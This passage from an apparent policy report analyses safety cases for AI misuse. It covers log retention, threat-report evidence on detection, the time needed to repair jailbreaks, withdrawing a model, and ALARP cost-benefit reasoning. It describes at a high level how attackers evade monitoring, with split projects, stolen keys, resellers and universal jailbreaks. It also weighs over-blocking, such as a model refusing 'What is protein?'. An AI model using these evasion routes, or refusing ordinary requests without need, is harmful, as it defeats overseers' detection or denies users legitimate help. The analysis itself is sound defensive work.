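
Attackers can also divide work between companies. A user in China who was writing software for suppressing air defences used Claude alongside a separate model that ran on an internal network. Anthropic could see only the part of the project that passed through Claude, however long it kept its logs.

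### Data retention and privacy

A developer needs a record of requests to connect those made on different days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Some jailbreaking involves hundreds of attempts, and espionage or extortion campaigns become visible only when classifiers can analyze many requests together. Anthropic already kept consumer conversations, so the new rule mainly affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. The rule also applied to customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, since attackers could otherwise have avoided log review by using a reseller.

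Many of those businesses objected. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold information that they have promised, or are legally required, to keep private. Their stored prompts are a target for thieves, and almost everyone whose data they contain has done nothing wrong. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. According to Axios, the company wrote in a risk report that the rule could seriously hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

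Anthropic replied that its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it. These limits reduce the risk that staff will misuse the data, but a customer whose contracts forbid sharing the data still cannot use the model.

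OpenAI tried to avoid the conflict between monitoring and customer privacy. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it acknowledged that its existing checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each interaction separately, although some serious risks show up only across several. It proposed Private Safety Processing, a system that would let software compare interactions while the content stayed on the customer's infrastructure or was encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff would learn only the type and severity of an alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check this claim, because OpenAI had not published the technical details when it previewed the system in August.

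CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed its data retention policy in September, less than three months after introducing it. Under the new arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software still scans a rolling window of traffic, but it sends alerts to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. More than 100 customers helped design the arrangement. Many of them seem to have accepted monitoring and objected mainly to Anthropic holding the data.

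The compromise complicates the coverage claim. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November 2026, still sets a default retention period of 30 days for Fable 5 and its successors. Until the new system is ready, however, eligible customers can use these models for their own internal business applications with no retention. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but a developer in this position can no longer say that log review covers all traffic. It would have to argue that the exempt customers pose little risk.

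That argument is reasonable for a large bank's employees, but less so for someone who has stolen the bank's credentials. Anthropic itself says such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Once monitoring is running, alerting customers works well against a thief, because the bank wants to catch them, but it works badly if the customer is the abuser. If an attacker uses credentials stolen from three companies, each company may receive alerts about only its part of the attack, so the safety case would have to show that someone can combine the alerts.

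Thirty days may also be too short. If a campaign lasts longer, the developer may have deleted the campaign's earliest requests before becoming suspicious.

### What threat reports reveal about detection

Developers' threat reports are the main public evidence of how monitoring performs against real attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers claimed to work for security firms and gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

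Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity, which at its peak involved several operations per second. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. By then the attackers had broken into a handful of their targets, and there were signs that they had passed their access to other teams. The report gives no start date, so we can't tell how quickly Anthropic noticed, but it says the deception worked long enough for the attackers to launch their campaign.

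This shows that monitoring can detect a campaign, but it counts against the claim that a developer will notice before serious harm is done. It also suggests that a group sending thousands of requests in a burst is easier to catch than one working at a human pace, which might not have stood out.

The 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares some of them with the espionage campaign.

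| Operation | How it came to light | How long it ran | What the users had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked espionage | Sustained activity triggered detection | Not stated | Broken into a handful of about 30 targets |
| Hacktivist attacking European political groups | Not stated | A month, on stolen keys | Gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key | Taken over a terabyte of data from one company |
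| Guided-weapons group in Yemen | Internal investigation | Not stated | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | Not stated | Supplied material for daily radio broadcasts |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated | Reached no real audience |

In the cases where the report gives a duration, the misuse lasted weeks, but harm can take only hours. One of the extortion group's intrusions went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Influence operations are slower, which gives a developer more opportunity to intervene. Anthropic says it disrupted one network of about 70 fake news sites early, before the network had built a real audience, but it had already published at least 8,913 articles. Some of them appeared on 11 September 2025, and the report covers disruptions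 from December onwards, so the network seems to have run for at least 11 weeks.

Bans did not always keep people out either. The operator of a fake-news business in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects the people behind it to try again. Anthropic has therefore built detection around their behaviour, which is harder to change than an email address. Stolen keys are a bigger problem because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner, and an attacker who loses one key can switch to another. The uplift calculation treats a ban as a delay, which may be very short for someone with a supply of stolen keys.

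A ban can also come after the user has what they need. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that work without Claude, and a consultant in Mali had used Claude to design a national surveillance system that runs on local models. Banning the consultant's account stopped further design work but did not affect the system.

None of this directly tests the monitoring on Fable 5. Except for one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), the misuse involved less capable Claude models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or on Mythos-class models, and credits their safeguards with making such work much harder. That may be right, but attackers may also have preferred models that refused less often, or some may have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

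OpenAI describes a similar approach in a threat report quoted by Gizmodo, saying that it looks for patterns in how threat actors behave "rather than isolated model interactions". A reviewer cannot tell from this statement how often the company finds such patterns.

### Estimating how much goes unnoticed

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. The total number of abusive accounts is unknown, so these could be nine tenths of them or a twelfth. A rise in bans could mean better detection or more abuse. The people a developer misses are also probably more careful than the ones it catches, so it can't assume that the missed accounts are used for similar things.

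Tips from outsiders offer a rough check on a developer's monitoring. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, two came to light through tips and seven through Anthropic's own work. The share of all such operations that Anthropic detects is still unknown, because there may be others that nobody has found. A better measure is the share of operations found by outsiders that the developer already knew about. If outside investigators found ten and the developer had independently caught six of them, its detection rate might be around 60%. Even this would apply only to operations that outsiders can see, such as fake news sites. Journalists are unlikely to find someone quietly asking about pathogens.

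Planted attacks give a more direct measurement because the developer knows how many there were. A red team opens accounts as an outsider would, works through a realistic project using a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers, and records whether anyone notices and, if so, after how many harmful answers. The people reviewing alerts should not know that a test is under way. The Frontier Model Forum lists exercises between red teams and defenders as one possible way to assess safeguards.

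By the rule of three, if the developer catches all of 60 planted attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is about 5%. But the attacks have to be independent, so 60 attacks that use the same technique count as little more than one. They should also include the difficult cases: work split across accounts, stolen credentials, cloud resellers and customers with zero data retention. Otherwise, a high average catch rate could hide a route on which the developer catches nobody.

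At the rates in the first invented example, an outside auditor who read a random sample of unflagged traffic would hardly ever find a malicious request that the monitor missed. The monitor misses one such request among 10 million each day, so a sample of 10,000 requests would have about a one in 1,000 chance of including it. The audit would also expose thousands of innocent conversations to another reader.

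Auditors can test monitoring by planting attacks, or by running a different detection method over the same logs and investigating where the results differ. They can also check facts that a developer would otherwise only assert, such as what share of traffic the logs include, how many alerts went unread, and how old the oldest unread alert was.

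## Claims about response time

Monitoring prevents harm only if the developer acts on what it finds before the attacker has finished. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it said that it and its partners sought to be the first to find major jailbreaks and to fix them before malicious users could exploit them. As an inequality, the claim is:

```
time to detect + time to confirm + time to fix  <  time to harm
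```

| Term | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Evidence that would support an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | An attacker has a working jailbreak | The developer gets an alert or report | Planted jailbreaks; the lag between public posts and the developer's first record of them |
| Time to confirm | The developer gets an alert or report | Someone with authority agrees that the jailbreak is real and how severe it is | Records of past reports, including those that arrived at night |
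| Time to fix | The developer has confirmed the jailbreak | The jailbreak and its close variants fail everywhere the model is on offer | Timed repairs that outsiders have retested |
| Time to harm | An attacker has a working jailbreak | Cutting off the model would no longer prevent the harm | Threat models, capability tests and trials with novices |

Time to harm can be much shorter than the attacker's whole project. Once an attacker has collected every answer they need from the model, the developer can't stop them by repairing the safeguards, even if the attack is months away.

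Averages are a poor guide to whether the inequality holds. Suppose nine repairs in ten take 3 days and the tenth takes 40 days. The average is under 7 days, which looks safe against an attacker who needs 30 days, but one repair in ten comes too late. A cautious developer would compare its slowest plausible response with the fastest plausible attacker.

### Three policies and a month's grace

The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes three policies for keeping risk below the threshold T:

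- Test before release, and deploy only if the estimated risk is below T.
- Keep testing for as long as the model is available. Red-teamers may spend months on a search, look online for jailbreaks that other people have shared, and buy them on black markets.
- Correct a dangerous deployment within a month. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

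Testing before release gives the developer some initial margin below T. Continued testing shortens the time to detect a problem, since far more people attack a model after release than before, and some publish what they find. The correction policy limits how long the developer may take to confirm and fix it.

Clymer and colleagues call the length of this one-month grace period arbitrary and use it as a stand-in for however long a developer cautiously expects to need. They word the promise in two ways. In their summary, the month starts when the developer sees risk rising towards T. In the full safety case, it starts when the developer identifies risk above T, so a developer could keep its promise while risk stayed above T for a month. The summary's wording is safer, but it requires the developer to forecast the risk, and a developer cannot foresee someone suddenly posting a universal jailbreak.

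### A simulation of sudden failure

Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to address that case. Novices begin attempts at random times. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. People who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and advance faster. The simulation calculates how long each of them would have needed to reach the same chance of success without safeguards, then continues from that point on the curve for a model without safeguards. Averaging many runs gives the risk at each moment, expressed as a yearly rate.

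With the example parameters, risk settles at a low level in the months after release. It climbs once the jailbreak appears, crosses T three months later and eventually levels off again. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a one-month grace period is short enough.

However, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the grace period begins when the developer identifies the risk. The developer therefore has only about two months to identify the risk. If the developer found out after the jailbreak had circulated privately for ten weeks, risk would cross T about three weeks later, before the one-month grace period ended.

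The result assumes, among other things, that a jailbroken model behaves like a model without safeguards. This is cautious, because some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. It also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when they start, which is probably false for a public jailbreak because it could attract new attackers.

The remaining assumption is that how fast a person progresses depends only on their current chance of success and which model is available. But two people with the same chance of success may need different things. One may have finished the laboratory work and lack only a few answers that the safeguards were blocking, so a jailbreak could help them almost at once.

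The length of the delay also depends on the curve that relates time to success. In the invented example given earlier for the uplift model, each day of work is equally likely to bring success. Safeguards that slow attackers by 1.8 days per request keep the expected number of successes at about 0.06 a year. If the safeguards suddenly failed, the rate would jump to about 0.6 a year on the same day, because people already making attempts would become ten times as likely to succeed each day. There would be no three-month delay, and so no room for a grace period. A delay appears only if attackers have to build up progress before they can succeed, so the developer needs evidence that they do.

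The published pseudo-code counts a person's progress from before the jailbreak twice, which overstates the risk. If the code behind the three-month result does the same, risk would take longer than three months to cross T with those parameters. The parameters are illustrative in any case, so a real developer cannot use either the one-month or the three-month figure.

### Slow projects and fast attacks

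Biological weapons are the most favourable case for the inequality. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each question depends on the result of the last experiment, the attacker has to keep returning to the model, and fixing the jailbreak in the meantime stops them from getting the remaining answers.

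Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might quickly get a useful plan from the model and carry it out later without the model. It had no confident view on how likely this was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. If the plan alone is enough, repairing the safeguards during the months of laboratory work that follow would be too late.

Cyberattacks can be much faster. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

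The Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, roughly as a universal jailbreak would. But no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, so a real company would probably take longer to break into. Even if it took ten times as long, the attacker would finish in a little over two days, and a one-month grace period would be useless.

Clymer and colleagues concede that a developer probably could not update its safeguards quickly enough to stop harms like this, and they leave the problem open. A developer can still take several measures against such harms, but most of them have to be in place before the attack starts.

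A developer can set its real-time classifiers to block too much at first and relax them later, so that early mistakes mostly inconvenience users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to let more harmless requests through. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

It can also let software suspend an account, or switch it to a weaker model, without waiting for a person to decide. This could cut the response time to seconds, but every false alarm would interrupt somebody's work, about 10,000 times a day with the monitor in the earlier example. Waiting for several flags before acting would reduce that number but give attackers more time. The automatic response also does nothing if the jailbreak evades the monitor that triggers it.

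Finally, the developer can offer the most dangerous abilities only to organisations it has vetted. Fewer people could then start a fast attack, although someone with a stolen key still could.

Potential victims can prepare too. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. In the uplift model, better-defended networks lower the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. Clymer and colleagues leave such arguments out of their safety case, and an AI developer has limited control over how quickly hospitals and power companies update their systems.

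When harm can happen quickly, a developer can't rely much on responding after an attacker has a jailbreak, so the safety case has to depend more on how hard jailbreaks are to find and how little they let an attacker do.

### How quickly developers have repaired safeguards

Research on quick repair began because defences kept failing. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, noted that attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block whole families of them after seeing only a few examples.

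To test this, they used six families of jailbreak against three models, each with a classifier that screened requests. They compared five ways of repairing the defences. For each, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on the successful jailbreaks, so that the repair would cover more than the exact prompts the developer had seen. The best method retrained the classifier on these variations together with harmless requests.

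After seeing one example from each attack family, that method cut the success rate of attacks from those families by an average of 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. Without the variations, the retrained classifier still let through 12% of attacks on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

The experiment by Peng and colleagues tested only the repair. They started with successful jailbreaks and assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. They also chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting a technique until it worked on the repaired system. They warn that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to find ways around it, and that quick repair may not be enough where a single answer can cause substantial harm.

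Anthropic tried the approach in 2025 on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the 2024 experiment because the later prompts came from people trying to break the safeguards, although those people were not responding to the repaired version. The repair also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

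Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, for a total of between an hour and a half and two hours 40 minutes. If an attack were as fast as the quickest Zero Energy run, the developer would have roughly two and a half to four hours left to notice the jailbreak, confirm it and deploy the new classifier. Anthropic said that deployment could take days. It expected that adjusting classifiers would often take 1 to 10 days in practice, and that responding to an attack that exposed a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months.

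OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a faster repair. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers could take control of a session about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI itself. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. However, they were partly ordinary software flaws, which are usually easier to fix permanently than a weakness in how a model or classifier processes language.

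Work on OpenAI's biological safeguards went more slowly. Between May and August 2025, the AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which the two teams discussed about once a week. OpenAI addressed some by changing its products, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining classifiers. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished. Fixing vulnerabilities can therefore also shorten the time it takes to detect later jailbreaks.

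All these times are measured from when the developer gets the jailbreak. Bounties can help the developer get it sooner. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, and later set rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks of its live safeguards. It calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled tester about $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. If criminals pay more, some finders may sell to them instead, so Anthropic also hires firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks. It thinks an attacker is unlikely to find or buy a good jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters and red-teamers do. The bounty programme can't confirm this, because it doesn't reveal jailbreaks that people keep secret.

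In June 2026 Anthropic also pledged to create a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity. With round-the-clock staffing, a report sent on a Friday evening would no longer wait until Monday.

Anthropic's promise of immediate action applies only after a jailbreak is confirmed, and Anthropic set no time limit for confirming it. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, when the developer can only limit the damage. A time limit for responding to dangerous jailbreaks that nobody has yet used would be more useful for a safety case.

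### One technique and its variants

A developer can truthfully report that it has fixed a jailbreak even if a slightly different version still works. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not measure how well the new classifier handled other techniques.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that the difference matters. According to the cybersecurity site Penligent, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. In the system card, OpenAI commits to reproducing, mitigating and retesting jailbreaks as people report them, but retesting with only the original prompt would not show whether similar attacks still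 work.

In the 2024 experiment, the best repair cut the success rate of altered versions of a jailbreak only about 15-fold. An altered version that had worked half the time would now work about 3% of the time, so an attacker would need around 30 attempts instead of 2. That gives little protection unless the developer notices the failed attempts.

For this reason, the time to fix should end only when independent testers, given the repaired system and a description of the old technique, can no longer find a variant with reasonable effort. Sometimes nobody can determine when that happens. The Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying how well the final version worked.

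New jailbreaks will also keep appearing, so the developer has to consider how much of the time a working one is available, as well as how long each takes to fix. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. If each lasted five days, a new one could appear every 25 to 50 days without exceeding that estimate.

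Whether this much exposure is acceptable depends on how dangerous the exposed days are. If risk is a fifth of T while the safeguards work and five times T while a universal jailbreak is available, average risk would be 0.68 times T with one exposed day in ten and 1.16 times T with one in five. Anthropic's range would include both a model that is safe enough by this standard and one that is not. Attackers can also save their questions for the exposed days. Over a 60-day project they would have 6 to 12 such days, which might be enough for someone who can ask everything at once but not for someone who needs advice after each experiment.

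### Withdrawing the model

If a repair will take too long, the developer can take the model offline. This is the last resort in the policies of Clymer and colleagues, and it is important to their argument because it lets the developer meet the deadline even when it cannot fix the jailbreak.

Stopping a system is usually faster than repairing it, because it can be done before anyone understands what went wrong. For example, OpenAI describes an incident on 28 July 2026 in which security monitoring at the AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during cyber evaluations of OpenAI's models. The Institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. However, the incident was not a jailbreak, and the Institute had no paying customers to disconnect.

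A company with millions of users faces a harder decision. Businesses may have built the model into their products, competitors will be ready to take those customers, and the evidence of danger is likely to be incomplete when the company has to act. A developer that expects to lose a lot of revenue may well keep the model available for another week while it looks for a fix. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, which shows that a company can withdraw a leading hosted model quickly. But it acted because of a government order and disputed the need for it, so the suspension is weak evidence of what a company would do by choice.

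Partial withdrawal costs the developer less than full withdrawal, so a claim that it would happen may be more credible. While working on a repair, the developer could restrict the model to verified customers or send all requests on one subject to an older model. It would have to make the change on every cloud service that offers the model, since attackers will look for any it missed.

None of this is possible after a developer has published the model's weights. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro points out that developers cannot patch the copies people already have, so a bypass shared once can enable misuse indefinitely. The time to fix is then infinite, regardless of the developer's monitoring or staffing.

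The developer can still weaken the model before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, said in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when testers asked directly, and with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards. These rates do not measure how expert the answers were, so Moonshot's reduction may still limit what an attacker can do with the model. Because a developer cannot repair a model after publishing its weights, a safety case for open weights would have to rest on such limits or on society's ability to withstand the misuse.

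### What drills would show

Clymer and colleagues recommend in a footnote that developers practise responding before release. These drills would provide evidence for C2.1, the claim that the developer will correct the deployment in time.

A useful drill would begin with a planted attack of the kind used to test monitoring, or with a working jailbreak left on an obscure forum. The developer would learn how long its staff took to notice it, agree on its severity, and deploy a fix on every platform. Other testers would then try variants of the attack on the repaired system. A drill that began with a report already in the team's inbox would leave out detection, which could easily be the longest stage.

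Some drills should use a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix in time, so that the right response is to restrict access to the model. These drills would show whether anyone on duty has the authority to do that and whether the mechanism for doing so works. They could also expose technical problems, such as a product that stops working entirely when its model becomes unavailable.

A developer would need many drills to show that it reliably meets its response deadline. If it met the deadline in 20 out of 20 drills, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 14%, even if the drills resembled real incidents. Drills for withdrawing the model are the least likely to be realistic, because staff who know that the model will be back in an hour do not have to weigh the loss of customers. The developer can reduce this commercial pressure in a real incident by deciding beforehand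 who may withdraw the model and on what evidence, and by giving that power to someone whose pay does not depend on sales.

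## When the remaining risk counts as acceptable

After estimating the expected harm from a model, a developer still has to decide whether it is low enough. In the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the limit is the threshold T, but the developer chooses its value. Regulators of mines, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long faced the same decision. In Britain, whoever creates a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

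### The British rule and its figures

The rule goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which concerned a duty to prevent danger so far as was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner could omit a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", meaning that the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

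Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company may have to take a safety measure even if its costs somewhat exceed its benefits, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would be proportionate. HSE also accepts that harm will sometimes happen even when a risk is ALARP, so a successful jailbreak would not in itself show that a developer had done too little.

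The legal basis for the gross disproportion test is open to some doubt. SHP, a health and safety publication, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act that HSE now enforces. HSE's guidance still uses the test, although SHP reports that Lord Mance criticised it in a later appeal.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions:

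| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Keep the risk ALARP and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

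HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls all these numbers guidelines and says the 50-death limit applies directly only to major industrial installations.

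The limits for individuals are a poor fit for a model with worldwide effects. If misuse of the model raised everyone's yearly risk of death by one in a million, each person's added risk would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, but about 8,000 more people would be expected to die each year. The limit for accidents with many deaths is more relevant, although it has to be extended to much larger numbers of deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for chemical sites, assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. On that assumption, the limit for 1,000 or more deaths is 1 in 100,000 per year. The guidance put the upper limit of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10 million per year. Buhl and colleagues used the same figure in their illustrative objective for an AI safety case, so their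 objective is strict but has a precedent.

For 100,000 deaths, the limit of tolerability would be 1 in 10 million per year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI help for non-experts raised the experts' estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic on that scale by 0.1 percentage points, even with precautions. That increase is 10,000 times the limit. Even if ten developers shared it equally, each one's share would be 1,000 times the limit. This comparison applies HSE's figure well beyond its intended use, but the gap is so large that either the experts greatly overestimate the risk, or models this capable could not meet the standard that Britain applies to a chemical plant.

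HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. By those figures, a company should accept costs of up to 3 times the benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public, and 10 times for high risks to the public. HSE does not let a company rely on such a calculation alone, or use one to justify doing less than established good practice.

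### How many harmless requests to block

A developer could apply this method to its classifiers. In the earlier invented example for the uplift model, jailbreaking took attackers 0.2 days per request. Suppose each successful attack kills 100 people, and the developer could make its classifier stricter in two steps, each adding another 0.2 days. HSE's guidance for chemical sites valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the table uses £2 million. It also assumes that each blocked legitimate request costs the user £1 in lost time or a worse answer.

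| Step | Expected deaths averted per year | Value | Extra legitimate requests blocked per year | Cost | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.2 to 0.4 days per request | 9.5 | £19m | 50 million | £50m | 2.6 |
| From 0.4 to 0.6 days per request | 4.8 | £10m | 200 million | £200m | 21 |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify neither step. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer has to take the first but not the second, and with a factor of 2 it can refuse both. The second step is worse value because the classifier already blocks the most suspicious requests, so most of the additional requests it would block are harmless.

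HSE expects companies to vary the inputs, particularly when they use the calculation to argue against a measure. If there were one attempted attack a year instead of ten, the first ratio would rise to 26 and the developer could refuse both steps even with a factor of 10. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, the ratios would fall to 0.26 and 2.1, and the developer would have to take both steps.

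Blocking requests can also make people less safe. HSE notes that banning one solvent may lead people to use a more hazardous one. Similarly, a strict classifier may stop a hospital's security staff from finding a flaw, or lead users to switch to a rival model with weaker safeguards. The developer should subtract any resulting deaths from those it expects to avert. If the first step caused 4 deaths by blocking requests, the net number of deaths averted would fall to 5.5 and the ratio would rise to about 4.5.

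Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with Fable 5, which it launched with a much wider safety margin than any of its earlier models. At first, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests. It even sent users who asked "What is protein?" to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic defended the choice by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

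In August 2026 it released a more precise classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

Blocking a question about protein prevents practically no harm, so under ALARP almost any burden from blocking it would be disproportionate once a classifier can tell such questions from dangerous ones. The August change therefore seems justified if it did not make jailbreaking much easier. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests. An ALARP argument would also need to show how much effort jailbreaking took before and after the change, and Anthropic's announcement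 does not include that information.

In June, Anthropic had accepted more false alarms for a much smaller apparent benefit. It added a classifier because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the classifier prevented little harm, and a calculation like the one above might not have required it.

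A calculation does not always decide whether a risk is acceptable, though. HSE also gives weight to public concern, and cites the deaths of four young people who were canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993. The government then began licensing adventure centres, even though the historical risk of death was low. Anthropic likewise had reasons to act beyond the expected harm, since it was trying to get a government order lifted.

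### Restricting, delaying or removing the ability

A developer can't show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) by considering only its classifier. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) told operators of chemical sites to ask what more they could do and why they had not done it. The possible measures range from small improvements to giving up the activity.

Developers can offer the dangerous ability only to vetted users. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. Vetting can make strict safeguards for everyone else more reasonable. In the table, if half of the blocked requests came from people who could use a vetted service instead, the first step would cost £25 million and the ratio would fall to 1.3, before counting the cost of vetting.

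The developer could also delay the release. If jailbreaking takes 0.2 days per request, the invented model adds about 23 expected deaths a year. An eight-week delay would avert about 3.5 of them, a benefit valued at £7 million. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to wait unless eight weeks without the model cost people more than £70 million. A popular model is probably worth more than that to its users. But if each successful attack killed 10,000 people, that threshold would be £7 billion, and an immediate release would be much harder to justify.

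Feakins and colleagues prioritize eliminating a hazard over reducing its risk, as safety engineers usually do. Even if a developer cannot remove all of a model's knowledge of weapons, ALARP would require partial removal unless the loss to legitimate users were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A developer that never tested partial removal could not answer HSE's second question.

### Does the rule suit deliberate misuse?

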